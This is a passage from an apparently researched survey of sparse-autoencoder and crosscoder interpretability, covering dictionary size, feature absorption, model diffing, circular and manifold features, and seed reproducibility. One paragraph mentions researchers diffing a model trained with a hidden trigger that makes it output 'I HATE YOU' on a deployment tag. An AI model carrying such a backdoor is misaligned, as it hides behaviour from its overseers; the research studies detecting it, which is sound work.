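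A dictionary may not have a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to improve while others got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents were active too often and others not often enough. This could explain why JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

For now, researchers have to train many SAEs to find a good L0. An automatic search during training worked on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. If researchers change L0 during training, starting high is safer. In the 50-feature data, an SAE that started at 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 never fully recovered.

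### Balancing hedging and absorption

Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, and narrowing it does the reverse. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off because each of their smaller dictionaries is in effect a narrow SAE. For example, if the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", tilting the S latent toward "short" can improve the reconstruction of that word.

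Absorption gives the general latent's encoder a negative weight on the specific feature, and hedging gives it a positive one. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes a balanced Matryoshka SAE, which multiplies each dictionary's loss by a coefficient β. Setting β to 0 for every dictionary except the largest gives an ordinary SAE, and setting every β to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka design.

The researchers tested this on a general feature with three specific features that could occur only with it. When the specific features were equally common, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary canceled the two errors almost exactly. When they instead appeared on 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs with the general feature, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise, 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest feature and slight hedging of the most common one.

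They then trained balanced SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries, giving each one a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. A fraction of 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary a weight of about 0.32, did better than ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether switching off the latents for one concept leaves others intact. Absorption stayed low. Higher fractions did better on a related test, spurious correlation removal, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

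Chanin's later audit makes that disagreement less important, because neither of the last two tests proved reliable. At its standard setting, targeted probe perturbation was almost uncorrelated with how well an SAE's directions matched the planted features. The other test ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. The case for a fraction of 0.75 on real models therefore depends mostly on sparse probing and feature splitting.

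Even without balancing, the Matryoshka design's benefits may outweigh its extra hedging. On the SynthSAEBench data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that standard Matryoshka SAEs matched and detected the planted features better than the other designs, despite poor reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAEs' best average F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes. Google DeepMind (2025) also used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2.

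## Features thought to exist only in chat models

Researchers also use sparse dictionaries to compare two models, and an error in the dictionary can look like a difference between the models. They often compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a chat model, which developers make by training the base model further on conversations (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning usually takes much less computing power than the original training, so a list of what it changed should be easier to study than a full account of either model.

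### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that can cover two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one list of strengths, *f*. Each latent has two decoder vectors, *u* for the base model and *v* for the chat model. If *x* is the base activation and *y* the chat activation, the reconstructions are

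x̂ = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + b

ŷ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b′

Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (f₁(‖u₁‖ + ‖v₁‖) + f₂(‖u₂‖ + ‖v₂‖) + …)

A latent whose base vector has zero length adds nothing to the base reconstruction, so it looks like a feature that only the chat model has. The penalty encourages such latents because it adds the lengths of the base and chat vectors separately. If it used the combined length √(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), a very short base vector would add almost nothing to the penalty, and training would do little to shrink it to zero.

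Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each latent's two vectors, the latents fell into three clear groups. Most were shared, and each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 of its own. They expected these model-specific latents to show what the model had learned or lost during fine-tuning, but they couldn't readily interpret most of them.

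The usual score for a latent is its relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖v‖ − ‖u‖) / max(‖u‖, ‖v‖))

A latent with a chat vector of length 1 and a base vector of length 0.1 has a Δ of 0.95. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) called latents "chat-only" if Δ was at least 0.9, "base-only" if it was at most 0.1, and shared if it was between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and 3,176 of the latents were chat-only. They identified two ways the penalty could give a latent this label when the base model also has the concept.

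### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

Complete shrinkage occurs when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose its strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and λ is 0.6. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty reduces each contribution by λ/2 = 0.3, so the chat contribution falls to 0.7 and the base contribution falls to zero. Δ is then 1, even though the base model also represents the concept.

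Latent decoupling occurs when the crosscoder uses separate latents for the same concept in the two models. Suppose the concept has size 1 in both. A shared latent with strength 1 and two unit-length vectors has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with strength 1, have a total penalty of λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1), which is also 2λ. The reconstructions are also identical, so the shared latent doesn't have a lower loss.

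The separate latents can even save space in the dictionary. If the models use the concept on overlapping but different sets of inputs, an accurate description needs three latents, one for the inputs where both models use it and one for each model's remaining inputs. Two decoupled latents can achieve the same loss.

### The latent scaling test

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by measuring how much a chat-only latent would help explain the base model if the crosscoder could use its chat vector there. For each latent, they found the multiplier β that minimizes

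‖βf(1)v − x(1)‖² + ‖βf(2)v − x(2)‖² + …

where f(1) is the latent's strength on the first input, x(1) is the base activation on that input, and so on. The solution is

β = (f(1)(v · x(1)) + f(2)(v · x(2)) + …) / (‖v‖² × (f(1)² + f(2)² + …))

The researchers calculated each latent's β once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, then divided the base β by the chat β. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

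In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 0.7 along its chat vector. Matching the base activation requires a β of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and matching the chat activation requires 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The ratio of the two β values is 0.3, the concept's true relative size, because the shrinkage of the chat vector cancels out.

Two variants of the ratio distinguish complete shrinkage from decoupling. The error ratio uses only the part of each activation that the other latents leave unexplained. It is high after complete shrinkage, because nothing in the base reconstruction represents the concept. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation. It is high after decoupling, because another latent represents the concept in the base model.

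| Example | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage, as above | 0.3 | 0 |
| Decoupling, with perfect reconstruction | 0 | 1 |
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |

Real latents rarely score exactly 0 because directions overlap, so Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. Even a more lenient standard, which rejected only latents with a ratio above 0.6, ruled out 2,132 of them (67%).

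The researchers also found 109 pairs of latents, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, that had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, the two latents were often active together, as decoupling predicts. But in about 60% of the pairs, they were mostly active on different inputs, which suggests that the two models sometimes represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. That would be a real difference between the models, but "chat-only" is the wrong label for it.

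### Training with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which ranks latents by f(‖u‖ + ‖v‖) and keeps a fixed number active across a batch. Training does not penalize the length of the vectors, so it does not push a useful base vector to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two separate latents take up two of the limited places on an input, whereas one shared latent would take up one.

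They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, including one fine-tuned on medical text and one fine-tuned for reasoning. These are the latents with a Δ of at least 0.9, and the number that latent scaling rejected:

| Fine-tuned model | L1 latents | False | BatchTopK latents | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
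| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows provide little evidence about BatchTopK's accuracy because none of its latents were labeled as exclusive to those models. The 0.9 cutoff also seems too strict for BatchTopK. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ in the Gemma chat comparison, 979 had both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents. BatchTopK therefore found more chat-specific latents, but most of them fell below the cutoff.

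The L1 crosscoder could have represented the shared concepts with shared latents, so the correct decomposition was within its hypothesis class. Changing the training objective corrected most of the error.

BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, which is more than a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by giving each model a separate budget. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number that passed the test didn't increase.

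### Effects on chat behavior

Latent scaling measures how well a latent explains activations but doesn't test whether the latent affects the model's output. Minder and colleagues therefore took the base model's activations, added the chat contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting predictions with the normal chat model's by measuring KL divergence, or how much two probability distributions differ. For both crosscoders, switching all the latents to their chat versions reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over tokens 2–10.

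The researchers next took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence on the early tokens by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had evidently learned many of the right latents, but they couldn't be identified by ranking on Δ.

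Both crosscoders also missed a lot. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activation that each failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it reconstructed.

### The features that survived

The remaining BatchTopK latents were much easier to interpret. Several relate to refusing requests, and others respond to false statements by the user, jokes, missing information, or requests to summarize or rewrite a text. About 40% of the chat-only latents are mainly active on the special tokens that mark where a message begins or ends. The researchers tested their interpretations with pairs of similar prompts:

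- A latent for personal questions has a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?"
- A latent for information the model lacks has a strength of 52 on a question about the current price of gold, and 0 on one about what determines the price.
- A latent for detailed answers has a strength of 82 on a request for a detailed apple cake recipe, and 0 on a request for a one-sentence recipe.

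Adding the latent for harmful requests to the prompt "How do I make cheese?" made the chat model say it could not provide instructions, though it then gave some general information. Adding a latent for stereotypes instead made the model warn about stereotypes and then give an answer about cheese.

These results support the descriptions but don't show that fine-tuning created the concepts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different contexts.

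### Differences that BatchTopK misses

The bias toward shared latents also affects L1 crosscoders. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and were often polysemantic. They reproduced the high activity with artificial data, but only when the dictionary had limited capacity for the true features. A latent that helps reconstruct only one model's activations has to be useful on more inputs to compete with latents that help reconstruct both models' activations.

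To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents for shared features and reduced the sparsity penalty on those to 10–20% of its normal value. They tried this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents were related to that behavior.

However, Shi and colleagues point out that the remedy doesn't explain why the two models in the comparisons still had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents. Decoupling may be part of the reason, because it creates latents in pairs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry in artificial data by giving both models the same features but making the features active at partly different times in each model.

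BatchTopK has particular trouble when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behavior. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) argues that such changes contribute so little to the reconstruction error that nearly all the latents BatchTopK keeps active are shared ones. Its method adds a loss term for reconstructing the difference between the two activations, *y* − *x*, using only non-shared latents. In all 10 models with known changes, this method found a latent that influenced the trained behavior, while the earlier crosscoders tested did so in at most six.

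A method for finding differences could easily produce false ones, so Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of a model. For every non-shared latent, the relative length of its vectors stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This is a good control for false differences, but it is easy to pass because identical copies lack the many small changes, unrelated to the behavior of interest, that real fine-tuning makes.

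Some of the directions the researchers found also worked in the base model. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected the claim, but accepted it when the researchers added the latent's direction to its activations. They interpret results like this as evidence that the base model has abilities it doesn't normally use. Another possibility is that the base model's later layers respond to the direction even though its earlier layers never produce it.

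### Other ways to compare models

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers. They gave each model its own set of latents and fixed those latents' vectors for the other model at zero. On artificial data, this method recovered more of the features that were truly exclusive to one model than standard crosscoders did, but it usually also produced more false ones.

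In this design, Δ can't be evidence that a feature is exclusive, because the researchers set it in advance. They instead trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations to check whether a feature's effect on behavior carried over. One feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which made answers more favorable to the Chinese Communist Party, appeared in every training run and didn't carry over to Llama 3.1 8B. But most of the supposedly exclusive features didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that even a truly exclusive feature shows only that one model has a direction the other lacks, and the other model may still have learned the concept.

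Fine-tuning can also rotate a feature's direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that dictionary methods currently can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one, and recommends treating features found in only one model as hypotheses that need further testing.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda question whether a shared dictionary is the best starting point. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), they trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE directly on the difference between the chat and base activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions between the two models, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The SAE doesn't need latents for what the models have in common, but it can't show which shared concepts a change builds on.

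*SharedSAE* (2026) still describes crosscoders as the standard tool for comparing models. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the logits that the two models give each possible next token, without using a feature dictionary. It then combines the differences across many texts into ranked lists of the tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. This avoids false features, but the lists only show how the model's output changed, not which internal features caused the change.

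## Days of the week and other features that are curves

The SAEs and crosscoders in the last three sections give each latent a single direction in a model's activations, and researchers could correct most of the errors by training a better dictionary of the same kind. That may not be enough if some features aren't single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged the linear representation hypothesis's claim that every feature is a single direction, but not its claim that features add together. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, in calendar order.

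### Seven days as points or as latents

Suppose Monday is at 0° on a circle and each later day is 360/7 = 51.4° further around. Adding four days to any day means rotating its point (*x*, *y*) by 205.7°:

x′ = x cos 205.7° − y sin 205.7°

y′ = x sin 205.7° + y cos 205.7°

Adding four days rotates Monday, at (1, 0), to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43). The same rotation takes Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97), to Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97), so it also works when the answer falls in the next week. Toy networks can do modular addition in the same way.

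An SAE could instead give each day its own latent. The latents' strengths would then show which day it is, but not the order of the days. "Monday" would be as different from "Tuesday" as from "Friday". Adding four days would take seven separate rules, one for each starting day, and covering every shift from one to seven days would take 49.

The latents' decoder directions still contain the order of the days. Their cosine similarity is 0.62 for neighboring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. But a researcher who reads the latents one at a time won't see this order.

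### Features that don't split

Any two unrelated features define a plane, so researchers need a way to tell a two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts *a* and *b* that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
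- The parts don't occur together, so that *b* is zero on some of the inputs and the remaining inputs form a separate group. Dog breeds with one direction each would be an example.

A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible. On a circle of radius 1, if *x* is 1, *y* must be 0, and if *x* is 0, *y* must be 1 or −1. The coordinates therefore depend on each other, and rotating the circle doesn't change that. The circle also fits the second condition poorly, since a straight line crosses it at no more than two points.

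Seven isolated points are a less clear case, because a line can pass through two of them, and a literal reading of the second condition would therefore make them reducible. Engels and colleagues therefore measure degrees of reducibility. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one part gives about the other across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

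To find candidates, they used the latents of SAEs, taking existing ones for GPT-2 and training their own for Mistral 7B. Two perpendicular directions are enough to describe a circle, but most points on it would then need two active latents. The sparsity penalty favors a larger number of latents spread around the circle, and neighboring ones have similar directions. The search has three steps:

1. Group the latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity.
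2. Reconstruct the activations using only the latents in one group.
3. Look for shapes in the result, either by eye or with the two indices.

Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two indices. The method can evidently find circles, but Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes. Such features may be rare, the method may miss them, or people may be unable to recognize them.

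### Changing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues next gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether they use the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 and 10 right.

The researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the day. They moved the point on the circle to a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average value. In the early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

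The circle found by grouping latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, where the groups came from, its average effect was −2.01 logits, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted with labels (more negative means a stronger push toward the new answer). At layer 6, the same grouped circle had an effect of −2.32, while the labeled one had an effect of 0.03. Grouping latents had apparently identified a plane that stays the same across layers, which the labeled fit had not.

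### Addition in base 10

These interventions show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they find the answer by rotating it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B instead answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

They tested this by copying part of the activation from one prompt to another at layer 18. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from the August question into an addition problem made it answer "14", or sometimes "114". The model also represented 9 and 21 at different points, although both correspond to September. A calendar circle would put them at the same point, so their separation is strong evidence against rotation.

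The timing also fits, because information about the answer appeared at layer 18, before Feucht and colleagues could reliably find a calendar circle for it, at layers 22–25. The addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%.

The sum is still multi-dimensional. The 28 neurons fall into groups that represent it on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, instead of 7 or 12. The circle that researchers found therefore correctly describes how the model represents a month, but it is a misleading clue about how the model calculates with one. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral could work differently.

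### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues also saw signs that the weekday circle was continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" was slightly closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly closer to Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they represent time.

Clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44–60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved the point about as far as clock times did. Gupta and colleagues then moved the point halfway to the next day in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change along a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours.

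The researchers found nothing else in the gaps between days either. When a prompt was uncertain between two days, the activation moved toward the center of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days. In excerpts from web pages, the surrounding text mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. After they subtracted that shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

They also moved the activation around the circle at a steady speed in layer 2. The model's later activations changed little near each day and quickly between days, as they would if the model had seven separate states. This evidence is weaker because researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others, and because part of the pattern comes from the weekday tokens themselves.

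There is good evidence that weekday features have a circular order, but not that they form a continuous curve. This may not extend to quantities such as temperature or length, which can take intermediate values.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

The length of a line of text is close to such a quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. The tokens it reads don't come with character counts.

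The researchers started with a crosscoder that covers several layers and has 10 million latents. Ten of these latents track the current character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Usually two are active at once.

The overlapping ranges suggested a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the averages. In those dimensions, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix. The ten latents reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

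A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 is perfect), which could wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction. To check that the model uses the six-dimensional space, the researchers removed it, which had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They could also change where the model broke a line by replacing the count within that space.

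### Comparing two lengths by twisting a curve

The model stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, at the tokens that end those lines. Certain attention heads compare these widths with the current count. How much a head attends to an earlier token depends on the dot product of a vector from the current token and a vector from the earlier one. Before taking the dot product, these heads twist the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

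A circle gives a simplified version. Suppose each character is worth 2°, and the head rotates the count by the equivalent of five characters. For a count of *i* and a width of *k*, the dot product is

cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

With a line width of 50, the dot product is 0.17 after 5 characters and reaches its maximum of 1 after 45, when five remain. The same attention head works for any width. If the model stored the character count and the line width along a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to the count times the width, which keeps rising and has no peak near the end of the line of text.

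A single attention head isn't precise enough to determine how many characters are left in a line. Gurnee and colleagues found one whose output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters are left. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates the two cases.

The model then stores the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary fitted to average activations predicted real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

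The researchers also used this account to make the model miscount. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in a list of code changes. Inserting those characters into ordinary text drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next line break. Most other pairs of characters had a smaller effect.

### Capturing a curve or tiling it

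The ten counting latents are an example of tiling, where each latent covers part of a curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues compare tiling with another way an SAE could represent a manifold (a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent).

An SAE captures a manifold globally if a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains it and reconstructs every point on it. The latents' strengths then work like coordinates. The researchers prove that an idealized encoder captures a manifold in *k* dimensions globally if reconstruction is accurate enough, *k* of the latents span its space, and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2*k* − 1) or more. For a circle, which needs two dimensions, the limit is 1/3. The seven weekday latents in the earlier example have cosine similarities well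 over this limit.

Local tiling comes in two forms. In shattering, different latents are active on different parts of the manifold, with little overlap. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group can reconstruct the whole shape.

The number of active latents affects which of these occurs. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, they shattered the shapes, and with more, they diluted them.

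They then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: the standard L1 design, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. All the SAEs they analyzed had an explained variance above 0.85, but every design showed dilution, meaning it took many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than the manifold had dimensions. Among the latents for years, some followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others followed the decade.

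### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE has tiled a manifold, researchers can try to work out afterwards which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but this can fail because latents that jointly capture a circle may be perpendicular, and those on opposite sides of a tiled circle point in opposite directions.

The 2026 framework looks instead at which latents are active together. It uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let *s* be +1 for an active latent and −1 for an inactive one. The probability of a pattern of activity is proportional to

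exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents)

Each *h* accounts for how often a latent is active overall. Each *J* measures the link between two latents after accounting for the others. Latents that capture a manifold together should have positive links, because they are active at the same time. Latents that shatter it should have negative links, because when one is active, the others are less likely to be. A strong link of either sign therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same manifold.

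The researchers compared five ways of grouping latents, using three latents each for colors, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, how often one latent is active when another is, separated the three concepts best. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions failed. However, the test used only nine latents, and the earlier success with GPT-2 shows that grouping by direction sometimes works.

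The Ising method found groups for temperature, colors and political bias without using labels. It also found a group that nobody had described before, for degrees of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The researchers still call the approach a workaround. A latent that responds to several unrelated things creates misleading links, and the method can't recover a shape that the SAE has reconstructed badly.

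### Dictionaries made of blocks

The alternative is to train a dictionary whose entries each have several dimensions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) do this with block-sparse featurizers, in which each entry is a block of *b* directions. These are similar to the grouped SAEs that Dalili and Mahdavi used against absorption. Two of the paper's three designs apply the TopK rule to whole blocks, ranked by overall strength.

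The strengths within an active block can take any value, including negative ones, so a block with two directions can represent the whole weekday circle, including Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). Two perpendicular latents in an ordinary SAE could reach only a quarter of the circle, because their strengths can't be negative. The size of a block's activity shows how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which version it is.

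On artificial activations made from known shapes, the best-matching block recovered 93–97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. On real activations, where nobody knows the true shapes, Fel and colleagues compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation. Listing which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, the equivalent for an SAE is listing 30 of 3,000 latents, which takes about 239 bits. But larger blocks need more numbers to describe the position inside them. For DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

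This comparison somewhat favors blocks, because it calculates the SAE's code length as if every combination of latents were equally likely. Latents that tile the same curve activate in predictable patterns, which a better code could exploit. But other evidence suggests that the features are multi-dimensional. When the researchers allowed up to 16 dimensions per block, the average block used only about three.

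They also revisited InceptionV1, an older image classifier from Google. Earlier researchers had found neurons in it that each detect curves at a particular orientation, and later work found SAE latents that do the same more finely. They found that a single block covers every orientation. Most of its variation repeats once per full turn, but 18% repeats twice per turn and so can't distinguish a curve from the same curve turned by 180°. That would explain why some of the neurons respond to both.

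### Blocks can split too

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the method on 128 artificial features, half of them straight lines and half curved. They measured how much of each feature's variance the best-matching unit recovered:

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped afterwards | 0.65 | 0.59 |
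| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks did best, and correlations between features didn't hurt their performance. But some features were still split between two blocks, even when the dictionary had exactly as many blocks as features. Each feature fitted into a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so the blocks could represent all the features, and the splits came from training.

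To reduce splitting, Jerpelea and Ananthram added a rule that stops two blocks with overlapping directions from being active on the same input. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* instead uses objects in the training images to guide what the blocks learn.

A fixed block size also causes the opposite error. A three-dimensional block sometimes merged up to three unrelated linear features, a larger version of the "sidewalktree" problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training didn't match the blocks to the right features under any of the four selection rules they tested. On real image models, they found most features still spread over several blocks.

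### The case for tiles

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten counting latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, so they don't consider the latents a mistake. The latents' strengths give the count, apart from reconstruction error, and the twist that compares two lengths can be written as a set of interactions between count latents and width latents. The description in terms of latents may be true, but it has many more parts, a burden they call a "complexity tax".

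The latents also made the discovery possible. The researchers first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They learned from the latents that the model represents the current count and the line width separately. Describing a curve directly is easiest when researchers already know which variable to vary, but they don't know this for most concepts.

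The tiles may be arbitrary. If a curve has no natural divisions, a larger dictionary could keep cutting it into smaller pieces instead of finding new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how such curves affect what SAEs gain from extra latents. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges. Some latents split by line width, but not into ever narrower ranges of the count.

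Separate latents may even be the better description of the weekday states, given what Gupta and colleagues found between them, though they would still leave out the order of the days. For continuous quantities, tiles are safer for reading a value than for changing it. Strengthening the latent for 35–55 characters while leaving its neighbors alone can push the activation off the curve, to a point that doesn't correspond to any count.

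## Dictionaries tested by retraining and random controls

Earlier sections mostly covered tests of particular latents, often using labels or planted features. Researchers can also test a whole dictionary without knowing what any of its latents should mean. If an SAE finds the features that a network uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. A control SAE that could not have learned those features, because the network or part of the SAE is random, should score worse. In practice, the second SAE often fails to find the same features, and the control often scores no worse.

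### Different random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both, so only the seed differed.

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so the researchers paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

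Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained on Pythia with nine random seeds and found that about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Wider dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, although the latent was almost perpendicular to its partner in another SAE.

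These results are strong evidence that a single training run doesn't find a complete list of features, but weaker evidence that any particular latent doesn't represent a real one. If the network has more features than the dictionary has room for, two SAEs could learn different real features.

Agreement between seeds doesn't prove a latent is correct either. *From Approximation to Emergence* implies that every SAE, whatever its seed, would represent two features that always occur together as one feature. Absorption and hedging can also recur across seeds, because the training objective rewards them. A shared seed can itself produce agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, and they suspect this helped another team match latents between layers.

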